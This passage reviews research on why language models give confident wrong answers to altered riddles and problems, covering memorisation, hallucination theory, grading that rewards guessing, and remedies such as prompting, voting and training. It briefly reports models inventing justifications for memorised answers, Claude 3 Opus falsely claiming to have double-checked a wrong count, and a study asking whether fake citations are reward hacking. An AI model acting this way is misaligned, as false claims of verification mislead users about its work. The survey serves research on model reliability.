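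The researchers then checked which first digit each layer of the finished model favoured on the corrupted examples. In the next-to-last layer, that digit matched the true sum about 50% of the time and the memorised answer about 10%. In the last layer, it almost never matched the true sum and almost always matched the memorised answer. The model had evidently done part of the addition before the memorised answer replaced the result.

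Du and colleagues found support for this by taking activations from a copy of the model saved before it memorised the wrong answers and patching them into the feed-forward blocks of the finished model. This greatly weakened the memorised answers but barely affected ordinary addition. In one example, the model had memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, which is actually 7564. On this sum, the activation of the neuron that mattered most for the error fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards, while its response to other sums stayed broadly similar.

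A second task required models to combine two facts. To answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", a model has to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew and then recall whom Drew has a crush on. When the researchers removed information about the intermediate person, here Drew, from the activations, memorised wrong answers became less probable too, even though they don't logically require that information. Du and colleagues conclude that memorisation builds on the general computation and does not override it.

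This supports the suggestion that a model can register the deciding fact in an altered problem and still give the frequent answer. However, the comparison is limited because a memorised wrong answer in these experiments hardly affected any sum but its own, whereas in an altered problem the model gives the memorised answer to a prompt that only resembles the original. The models were also tiny and answered without writing out any steps.

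### When the prompt contradicts a learned fact

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) test the conflict between memory and the prompt more directly in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, which reran and extended experiments from three earlier studies. A typical prompt states that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, then begins the same sentence again for the model to finish. The model can copy "Indonesian" from the prompt or recall "English" from training.

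GPT-2 usually followed the false statement in the prompt and gave the true fact in only 412 of 10,000 cases, although it could complete every fact tested correctly without that statement. In altered riddles, models often give the memorised answer instead of following the prompt, so neither source consistently determines the answer. Repetition probably explains much of the difference, since GPT-2's prompt had just given the same sentence with an ending it could copy.

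GPT-2 copied the false statement most often when the two sentences had the same form. When only the false statement began with "Consider" and the subject's name, the model gave the true fact 2,186 times instead of 412. When both sentences began that way, it gave the true fact only 45 times.

Campregher and colleagues also changed the strength of certain attention heads that favour the true fact. They multiplied the attention these heads paid to the false word by a factor α, and GPT-2's count of true answers changed as follows:

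| α | True answers out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 412 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

These heads apparently suppress copying in general, whether the copied word is true or false. When the researchers put the true fact in the prompt instead, strengthening the heads made the model less accurate, and with α at 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 70% of the time.

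Some of the apparent recall was also copying from another part of the prompt. In 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the subject's name contained the answer, as it would in a question about which country the Bank of England is in. With α at 10, the model gave the true fact on 71% of these prompts and 23% of the others.

In Pythia-6.9B, a larger model, the heads were more specialised. One head favoured the false statement when the answer was a place and the true fact when the answer was a language. If heads in larger models are generally this specialised, adjusting a few of them is unlikely to fix every conflict between memory and the prompt.

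### No trace yet of a riddle or the car wash

The closest recent work on misleading cues, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), examines multiple-choice questions where a cue, such as a suggested answer, changes the model's choice. The researchers replaced individual attention heads' outputs with those heads' outputs on the same question without the cue, and counted how often the model returned to its original choice. In several model families, a small set of heads in the middle and late layers had most of the influence. Some of these heads attend mainly to the answer letter the cue points to.

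Heads in models with only pretraining also attend strongly to the suggested letter, which suggests that the mechanism exists before post-training. The evidence here is weaker because the researchers measured attention in those models but did not patch single heads. A suggested letter is also a much simpler cue than a short distance or the opening of a famous riddle.

A limited search found no study that traces an altered riddle or the car wash question through a large model in this way. Li and colleagues did edit parts of the car wash prompt, and found that hiding, neutralising or contradicting the distance moved all seven models toward "drive". Changing the goal had smaller effects that went in different directions. This suggests that the distance has the stronger influence, but it doesn't show whether the models fail to infer that the car has to be at the car wash, or infer it and give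 it too little weight.

Patching could help separate these possibilities. Researchers could take activations from a prompt that states that the car must be there and insert them, layer by layer, into the model's run on the original prompt to see where adding the missing fact changes the answer. They could also check whether the original activations already contain that fact.

One suitable model is Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that often failed the altered riddles of Fascendini and colleagues. The steering, addition and copying experiments used much smaller models, with at most 9 billion parameters. None of those experiments examined a model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, so they provide little evidence about how a frequent answer might override such reasoning partway through.

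## Why does the wrong answer sound confident?

The small models that memorised wrong sums wrote them in the same form as the right ones, with no sign that an earlier layer had favoured another answer. Chat models can express doubt, but often they don't. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. On three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call this kind of fluent falsehood a hallucination.

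All three replies were dates in the requested format. Almost every sentence in the training text helps a model learn grammar and tone, but a particular birthday may appear in a single obituary or nowhere. A model can therefore write a fluent sentence about a birthday without having learned the date. Exceptions to a common pattern can also be rare in the training text. It contains many confident explanations of why the surgeon is the boy's mother, but probably very few similar stories in which the surgeon is his father.

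### Tone, stated confidence and probability

The tone of an answer, the confidence a model states in words and the probability it assigns to the answer can all differ. Suppose a model gives "mother" a probability of 55% and "father" 45%. Greedy decoding produces "The surgeon is the boy's mother", the same sentence it would produce if the probability were 99%. If the user then asks how sure the model is, the reply is also generated text. It might be "95%", because nothing in the basic procedure ties that number to the original 55%, and only training can make them match.

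A model is well calibrated if answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Such a model can still sound far too sure. If it has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, its probabilities are accurate, but it still writes one date as if it were a fact. Kalai and colleagues point out that stating the real odds would often sound unnatural, since people don't say they are 1/365 certain of a date.

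Ni and colleagues measured the probability that six older chat models assigned to their answers and found that it averaged 0.765 for wrong answers. In questions about film directors and song performers, this probability tended to be higher when the wrong answer often appeared alongside the film or song on Wikipedia. The 0.765 figure probably overstates the models' confidence, because the researchers averaged the probabilities of each answer's tokens. If a model gives "Elton" 0.40 and then "John" 0.99, the mean is about 0.70, but the probability of the whole name is about 0.40.

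### Why pretraining produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that pretraining would lead to false statements even if the training text contained no errors. Their proof connects writing with a yes-or-no test. Take all the plausible texts of some kind, such as statements about birthdays, and divide them into valid ones (V) and errors (E). Half of the test consists of texts from the training data, which are all valid, and the other half consists of random errors. Any language model can take this test if we count a text as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the model's error rate on this "is it valid" test, and err is the probability that the model itself writes an error, then

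err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from comparing how often a false text appears in the test with how often the model generates it. Each false text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates any false text it accepts with a probability above 1/|E|.

Valid texts that the model rejects lead to errors less directly. Suppose they make up a tenth of the training data. A calibrated model must then also produce texts from below the threshold about a tenth of the time. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, so the rest must be errors. The last term, δ, measures how far the model departs from calibration at this one threshold. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because otherwise rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's predictions.

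For a question about one person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If a model gives every date a probability of 1/365, each date falls just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The bound is then 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model actually writes a wrong date 364 times out of 365, or 99.7% of the time.

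Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing from the training data by counting those that appear exactly once. A large number of these suggests that many other facts never appeared at all. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item would be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem doesn't imply that the model forgets facts it has seen once. Models rarely get country capitals wrong because each one appears many times in the data.

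The full bound subtracts several corrections, the largest of which is (35 + 6 ln N) / √N for N training examples. With 100 million examples, this correction lowers the 20% by about 1.5 percentage points. With one million, the reduction is almost 12 points, so the simple version of the rule holds only for very large collections of facts.

This theorem covers facts that follow no pattern, so it doesn't explain errors on altered problems, where the prompt supplies the deciding fact. Kalai and colleagues briefly mention a more relevant cause, a mismatch between the training text and the question. Their example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. A high probability for "mother" is well calibrated on text where prompts like the surgeon riddle nearly always lead to that answer, but it is overconfident when someone changes the riddle.

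### How grading can reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so even a random guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining.

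A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points, the average value of a guess is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score if a guess is 60% likely to be right | Average score if a guess is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
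| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two percentage points higher. Adding a point for each right answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer would give o4-mini −51 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4.

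Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Some graders may also reward a confident tone. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that language models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers and often mark fluent falsehoods as correct.

In April 2026, *Nature* published a revised version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, with an experiment on four models. The researchers had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors, but every model gave fewer right answers. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for example, fell from 71% to 61%. When each error carried a one-point penalty, abstaining raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have a reason to reject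 the more cautious version, but the experiment doesn't measure how much existing overconfidence comes from such decisions.

### Is guessing a choice?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the claim that models hallucinate because they are rewarded for guessing. It argues that a model only computes the next token, so it doesn't choose between answering and abstaining. On this view, incentives can change the style of the text but can't stop the model from generating it.

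This objection is weak, because "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, and training can make it more probable. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on about 200 invented species of microbe and allowed them to answer "NA". The models made up an answer 33.6% of the time overall. GPT-5-nano did so for only 0.5% of the names, and Llama 3.2 3B for 92%. A model that replied "NA" to everything would have had a perfect score, so the test doesn't show which models can distinguish questions they can answer from those they can't. But it shows that some next-token predictors can abstain very reliably.

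Researchers also disagree about whether hallucinations are inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that some baseline rate is guaranteed and that grading makes it worse. OpenAI replies that models can abstain when they are uncertain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system never hallucinates, but a general assistant has the harder task of working out for itself which questions it can't answer.

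*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but don't separate the two experimentally. The newer study is designed to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model should be about equally bad at retrieving an answer in both cases, but the honest reply differs.

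The incentive explanation also fits some errors better than others. It can explain why a model guesses an unknown birthday. But if a model assigns 95% probability to "mother" on the altered surgeon riddle, a penalty that favours answering only above 75% confidence would still favour that answer. Better grading would help only if training also lowered the model's confidence in the familiar reading.

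### What does post-training do to calibration?

The standard evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from two charts that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. The model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred outputs, but matched it less well afterwards. Kalai and colleagues reprinted the charts in 2025, but results from one older model are weak evidence about current ones.

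Some loss of calibration, in the narrow sense used in the error bound, may be desirable. A model that never invents birthdays has to write "I don't know" much more often than the phrase appears in its training text, which makes δ large. It matters more to users that a model answers only when it is likely to be right.

In a newer experiment, reported in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, researchers told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how much credit they would get for abstaining. All four abstained more often as the credit rose. With the equivalent of a one-point penalty, telling the models the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

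But the models didn't abstain often enough. With the equivalent of a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering nothing. At a penalty of 3, answering was worthwhile only above 75% confidence, but a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. This is good evidence that these post-trained models were overconfident on obscure facts, but it doesn't show that post-training caused the problem, because the researchers didn't test the same models before post-training. An open model with both versions available would allow a direct comparison.

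### Consistent answers can still be fragile

People who can't see a model's probabilities can estimate its confidence by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable this measure is. They took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 of its samples and added a made-up conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same plausible wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis after the other agents gave that name.

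Agreement between samples is a poor guide to how much opposing evidence it would take to change a model's answer. A model that gives the right answer 99% of the time has a 74% chance of giving it 30 times in a row, and a model that gives it 99.9999% of the time is almost certain to do so. The log-odds in favour of the right answer are 4.6 for the first model and 13.8 for the second. If a false claim from other agents lowered the log-odds by six, the first model would probably answer wrongly, while the second would almost always still be right.

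Xu and colleagues propose measuring how well a model knows related facts. If the answer to a question is a university, for example, they might also ask where that university is. They multiply the rate of correct answers to the main question, p, by the geometric mean of the rates for m related questions:

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

If a model always gets the main question right and gets four related ones right 100%, 80%, 80% and 50% of the time, the score is 0.32^(1/4), or about 0.75.

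They tested the measure on four models, again using questions that each model had answered correctly every time. Under pressure from peers, accuracy fell by 11% to 19% on the 35% of questions with the highest scores, and by 23% to 29% on the 35% with the lowest. The measure therefore captures a difference between questions that consistency alone doesn't show. But another model rated the high-scoring facts as better known and easier, so part of the difference may come from how often those facts appear in the training text.

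Some tests applied milder pressure by adding statements that were all true but concerned the wrong candidate, such as facts about Leibniz before a question whose answer was Newton. The drop to 33.8% came from unanimous false answers, so it doesn't show what happens when a user adds harmless background information. The drop may also be unusually large, since Qwen3 still got 62% of the low-scoring questions and 81% of the high-scoring ones right when it was shown unanimous wrong answers from peers in the main experiments. Agreeing with a unanimous group can also be reasonable, since the model had no way to detect that the researchers had invented the group.

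### Reasons that follow the answer

Chat models often answer in the first sentence and give their reasons afterwards. These written reasons come too late to have produced the answer, and they depend on it because the model continues from the text it has already written. In ordinary writing, an answer usually comes with reasons in its favour and seldom with a retraction, so the most likely continuation is a defence of whatever answer came first. For example, Le Chat answered "the boy's mother" and then gave a lesson about stereotypes.

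A model can give the same reasons for opposite answers. In Wunderlich's car wash test, Perplexity's Sonar gave the same argument about calories and pollution both when it recommended driving and when it recommended walking, so the argument can't have determined the choice by itself.

Reasons that a model writes before its answer can affect that answer. Kalai and colleagues asked models how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten tries, DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly answered "one". Language models process the word as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than individual letters. Spelling it out makes the letters easier to use, which very likely helped R1 reach its answer.

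Writing the reasons first can also make things worse. When Xu and colleagues had Qwen2.5 reason before answering, its loss of accuracy under peer pressure grew from 25.7% to 31.6% on the low-scoring questions. Perhaps the model worked the peers' false answer into its reasoning. Asking a model to reconsider after it had answered reduced the loss in nearly every setting, so models don't always defend their first answer. But a model's claim to have checked its answer is weak evidence that the answer is right. Claude 3 Opus, for example, said it had double-checked a wrong count of sisters.

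A model can give a bad argument for its answer and still cite a detail that influenced it. Researchers can test this by changing that detail and seeing whether the answer changes. In the car wash question, models that recommended walking usually cited the short distance. Li and colleagues' prompt edits suggest that distance was a real influence, although they tested different models. The explanations are less helpful for understanding why the need to bring the car had so little effect, even in the reply where Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it.

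## Which remedies work, and how well?

A model can mention that the car has to be at the car wash and still recommend walking. One possible remedy is to make the model write down the user's goal before it recommends anything, so that the goal can affect the answer.

### Stating the goal first

Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, tested this idea in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. The prompt told the model to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order, a format people use to prepare for job interviews. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away, 20 times under each of six conditions.

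| What the prompt contained | Replies that recommended driving |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 0 of 20 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| The role and facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 |
| The role and the four steps | 17 of 20 |
| The role, the four steps and the facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and some further background | 20 of 20 |

The facts included where the car was parked, but the model still had to work out that the car needed to be somewhere else. With the four steps, how the model described the task seems to have made the difference. All 17 correct replies described it in terms of the car, such as getting it to the car wash, while the three wrong ones described it in terms of the person. The model wrote this description before its answer, so the description could have influenced the answer, but Jo didn't test this by editing it.

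The rise from 0 to 17 correct replies is far too large to be chance. The differences between 17, 19 and 20 could be chance, since 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The experiment also tested only one model on one question. Jo didn't include a version where walking was the right answer, so a prompt that just pushed the model toward driving would have scored equally well.

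A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the same short prompt, it recommended driving 100 times out of 100. Jo then put the four steps inside the prompt of a working interview-coaching app, which has more than 60 lines of instructions. There, the model recommended driving in 0 of 20 replies with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

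Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate manual test, a reply opened with "Short answer: Walk" but ended by recommending driving, after the four steps led to the conclusion that the car had to be there. This explanation is plausible, but the long prompt also gave the model a job candidate's persona and asked for most answers in 30 to 60 words. A better test would move the answer to the end and change nothing else. The follow-up also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 on the bare question, so it's unclear how much the four steps contributed to the perfect score.

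### Do prompts still help when both versions count?

Li and colleagues tested three prompt instructions on their 100 paired scenarios, where a model has to apply a constraint in one version and ignore it in the other. One instruction told the model to think step by step, another to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and the third to break the goal into steps and resources. The team preregistered the analysis and tested each instruction on four models, for a total of twelve comparisons.

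Only one of the twelve estimates showed a reliable improvement after correction for the number of comparisons. Breaking down the goal raised the selectivity of DeepSeek R1, already among the most selective models, by 0.04. Six estimates were negative. For example, listing the necessary conditions left GPT-5.4's accuracy on the trap questions almost unchanged but made it 5 percentage points more likely to apply a constraint that wasn't present.

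A fourth instruction, analysed separately, asked the model to imagine that the most noticeable resource or place in the prompt was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the trap questions barely changed, so testing only those questions would have made the prompt look harmless. But on questions without the constraint, the model chose the constrained action 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

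In the researchers' earlier 500-prompt benchmark, one of these instructions, to list conditions, made Llama 4 Scout worse at the trap questions it was meant to help with. The share answered correctly ten times out of ten fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The instruction still appeared to work because the share across all prompts rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. That whole gain came from prompts with the constraint removed, where the share rose from 28.4% to 58.2%.

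These results don't contradict Jo's. In Jo's, Sonnet 4.5 started at zero on one question, whereas three of the four models in this study already got more than 90% of the trap questions right, so a prompt could barely raise their scores. The opposite error left more room for improvement, but no prompt reduced it by more than a few points. The margins of error were roughly 3 to 7 points either way, so the study could have missed a small benefit. On current evidence, a prompt can correct a model's answer to a particular trap question, but nobody has found one that reliably makes models better at deciding when a constraint applies.

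### Asking the model to reword the question

If one wording of a question fails to draw out a fact the model has learned, another might succeed. Faghih and colleagues had models write several paraphrases of a question and then answer it with those paraphrases still in the context. They report that the share of correct answers rose for six of the seven models they tested on part of SimpleQA.

| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Not attempted, before → after |
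|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 56.7% → 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 95.3% → 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 97.2% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |

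The method raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of correct answers by 3.1 percentage points and its rate of wrong answers by 28.7 points, or about nine extra wrong answers for each extra right one. For Qwen2.5 7B, the ratio was about 32 to one. These models mostly stopped answering "I don't know". The share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's attempted answers that were correct fell from 19% to 15%, so the extra answers were less accurate than the original ones.

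Only GPT-4.1 improved fairly clearly, with correct answers up 2.4 points and almost no increase in wrong ones. GPT-4o's wrong answers fell by 6.6 points and its correct ones by 2.5, though it is the only model that Faghih and colleagues count as a failure. If each wrong answer took one point off the score, only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would improve.

### When does a majority vote help?

Another common remedy is to sample several answers and take the most frequent one. This works only if the right answer is already the most likely. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each independent sample has a 40% chance of being right. A majority vote of three is right if all three samples are right (0.4³ = 0.064) or exactly two are (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.288). The vote is therefore right 35.2% of the time, less often than a single sample.

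For any odd number of votes n and a probability p that each sample is right, the chance that the vote is right is

Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1) / 2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k samples are right. With p at 40%, eleven votes give the right answer about 25% of the time and 101 votes about 2% of the time. With p at 60%, the same numbers of votes are right about 75% and 98% of the time. Voting makes the leading answer more certain to win, whichever it is.

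When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. If 40% of samples give the right answer and three different wrong answers get 20% each, a vote over many samples will nearly always choose correctly. Voting can also help when the right answer has many wordings and a wrong answer has only one, as long as all the right wordings count as one answer. But if most samples give the same wrong answer, as they may with "mother" in the altered surgeon riddle, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win.

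In Wunderlich's car wash test, GPT-5 chose driving, the correct answer, seven times out of ten. If 70% was its true rate, a majority vote over eleven answers would be right about 92% of the time. Voting would not help the 33 models that never chose driving in ten tries. The 92% figure also assumes that the answers are independent, which may not be true in practice. Answers from different models are especially likely to share errors, because models trained on similar text often make the same mistakes.

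The paraphrase experiments by Faghih and colleagues show both effects. On GSM8K, where most models usually get the right answer, taking the most common grade across all wordings raised every model's accuracy 2 to 5 percentage points above its average for single wordings. On SimpleQA, where the right answer is rarely the most common one, it lowered accuracy for 11 of the 13 models and raised it only for GPT-4.1, the most accurate model.

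Even on GSM8K, the gains from voting mostly recovered accuracy lost through paraphrasing. The vote was less accurate than the original wording in 39 of the 52 combinations of model and benchmark, and more accurate in eight. Some faulty paraphrases probably contributed to this, but the result still counts against rewording a question many times and taking a vote on the answers.

### Does longer reasoning help?

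Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on altered logic puzzles and sibling problems, but most of those comparisons involved different models, so reasoning was rarely the only difference.

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared several models with their reasoning mode on and off. They altered questions from MATH-500 and from AIME, an American mathematics competition, so that the original solution no longer worked. They also rewrote famous puzzles to make them trivial. In Fibonacci's rabbit problem, for instance, the number of rabbits grows each month, but in their version the only pair is "permanently infertile", so the number stays the same.

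| Model | Puzzles, reasoning off | Puzzles, reasoning on | AIME, off | AIME, on | MATH-500, off | MATH-500, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 29.6% | 47.1% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 42.7% | 20.8% | 53.5% | 23.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 50.7% | 46.7% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 52.2% | 46.1% | 49.8% | 48.0% |

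Reasoning clearly hurt the two Qwen models on all three sets and Claude on the puzzles. The other differences are within the margins of error. With reasoning off, the models still had an instruction to work step by step, so the comparison is between short solutions and much longer ones.

The models' replies often reflected the altered condition, as judged by another model that read the first 15 paragraphs of each reply. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B's replies reflected the condition 96% of the time with reasoning and 84% without. Of the replies that reflected it, 38% of those with reasoning were correct, compared with 74% of those without. In one case, a reasoning model's reply rejected the literal meaning of "permanently infertile" as too trivial, treated the rabbits as only temporarily infertile, and returned to the Fibonacci sequence.

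The researchers tracked this drift by comparing each paragraph of the reasoning with a solution to the original problem and a solution to the altered one. In the wrong answers, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the reasoning went on. This is a correlation, but it fits the rabbit example, in which the model began with the stated condition and later replaced it.

The same thing can happen after a model has reached the right answer. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes problems rewritten to ask for a different quantity. In one example, a model worked out the correct answer, −1, then replaced it with the original problem's answer, 20, and made up a justification. Models repeated original answers more often on older benchmarks than on newer ones, as one would expect if the older problems had appeared more often in training.

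Longer reasoning can also make models less accurate on easy questions. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models simple counting questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant mathematical statements. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but only about 85% to 90% of the time when prompted to reason at length. Accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high.

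Another version of the counting task made the question look like a famous paradox. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 again did worse when they reasoned longer. OpenAI's o3 did better when the prompt contained more irrelevant statements, perhaps because those statements hid the resemblance to the paradox. If so, the resemblance had led o3 to treat a trivial question as a hard one.

These findings may explain why reasoning helps on some altered problems and hurts on others. In the sibling problem, a model needs an extra step to count Alice. In the infertile rabbit puzzle, the answer is immediate, and extra steps mainly give the model more chances to answer the famous problem instead. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that, in models trained on other models' reasoning, going back to check earlier steps lowered accuracy on factual questions and raised it on arithmetic with changed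 rules. However, the models tended to go back where it did not help.

### What newer and larger models still get wrong

The models in the table above date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The best recent evidence comes from physics questions, where a familiar formula can stop applying when conditions change. For example, ½mv² no longer gives the kinetic energy of an object near the speed of light. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) measured how much accuracy fell when a question moved outside the range where its formula holds.

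In Google's Gemma 4 family, the drop was 57 percentage points in a small model, 28 in the 31-billion-parameter model, and 13 when the larger model also reasoned. But the larger version of IBM's Granite 4.2 had a bigger drop than the smaller one, and reasoning increased the drop for three models, including Qwen3.5-9B. No open model tested eliminated the drop.

Results for the strongest commercial models depend on the question set. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M3 lost 12 to 32 points on one set of altered problems. On another set, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 did about as well on the altered problems as on the originals. A good score on one set is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

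There is no comparable test of reasoning in recent models on riddles, because Fascendini and colleagues left reasoning mode off. They had little choice with Qwen3.5, because its replies repeatedly exceeded the provider's time limit when reasoning was on.

More reasoning is least useful when the problem is a missing fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that longer reasoning could lower accuracy on questions that depend on knowledge. On tasks that reward calculation, the main benefit of reasoning may be the chance to correct errors. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from their errors two to three times as often as ordinary models on such tasks. But on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, ordinary models recovered more often than reasoning models and were more accurate overall.

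### Cutting the reasoning short

Stopping a model's reasoning early might help if long reasoning gives it time to drift, but it can also reduce accuracy. When Jang and colleagues forced Qwen3-32B to answer after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy rose from 29.6% to 51.5% on the altered AIME questions but fell from 72.8% to 28.7% on the originals. The user would have to know in advance which kind of question they were asking to benefit from this remedy.

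A better compromise was a note in the prompt stating that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model must follow the instructions as written. The best of three versions raised accuracy from 29.6% to 42.7% on the altered AIME questions and from 30.6% to 40.5% on the altered MATH-500 questions, without lowering it on the originals. The margins of error overlap slightly, and the model still got most of the altered questions wrong. But the note takes little effort to add, and it removes a reasonable ground for treating an odd detail as a mistake.

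### Training for consistency

Prompts have to be added every time, whereas training could change the model's habits. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained three small models to restate each multiple-choice question, write a paraphrase, and check that the paraphrase led to the same option. For each question, Choi measured accuracy under three wordings, each with the answer options in several orders, and took the standard deviation across the wordings. The consistency score is

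−log₂(average standard deviation)

so a rise of 1 means that the average deviation has halved.

On general knowledge, all three models became more consistent and slightly more accurate. Llama 3.1 8B's consistency score rose most, from 2.19 to 2.63, which corresponds to a 26% fall in the average deviation. In mathematics, only Qwen3 4B improved on both measures. Llama became more consistent, but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%, while Mistral 7B became more accurate but less consistent.

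Part of Llama's gain may come from how the questions were selected. Choi kept only questions that the untrained Llama model had answered inconsistently, so almost any change to that model could make it look more consistent on them. This objection doesn't apply to the other two models, whose gains on general knowledge were smaller. The test questions were new to the trained models, but they came from the same four datasets and the same two paraphrasing models as the training questions, so the results don't show whether the gains carry over to questions that people write in their own words.

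Consistency training also targets only paraphrase failures. A model that learned to give the same answer to any similar-looking problem could get worse at altered problems, where the answer has to change. A safer training set would mix paraphrases with small edits that change the answer, so that the model couldn't succeed by always keeping its answer or always changing it.

### Training on altered problems

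When Nezhurina and colleagues trained a model on the sibling problem, it learned that template but still did poorly on a very similar one. Something similar is likely to happen with published sets of altered riddles, because once the riddles enter training data, models may solve them without getting better at new ones.

Varied examples may help. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes models trained on worked solutions to mathematics problems. One was trained on the same 579 solutions about eight times each. Another was trained on the same problems just as often, but with a different correct solution each time. Both solved the same problems at first. After further training on unrelated material, the model trained on repeated solutions lost the ability to solve many of them, but the other did not. This experiment didn't include altered problems, but it suggests that a test given immediately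 after training can fail to show how fragile the gain is.

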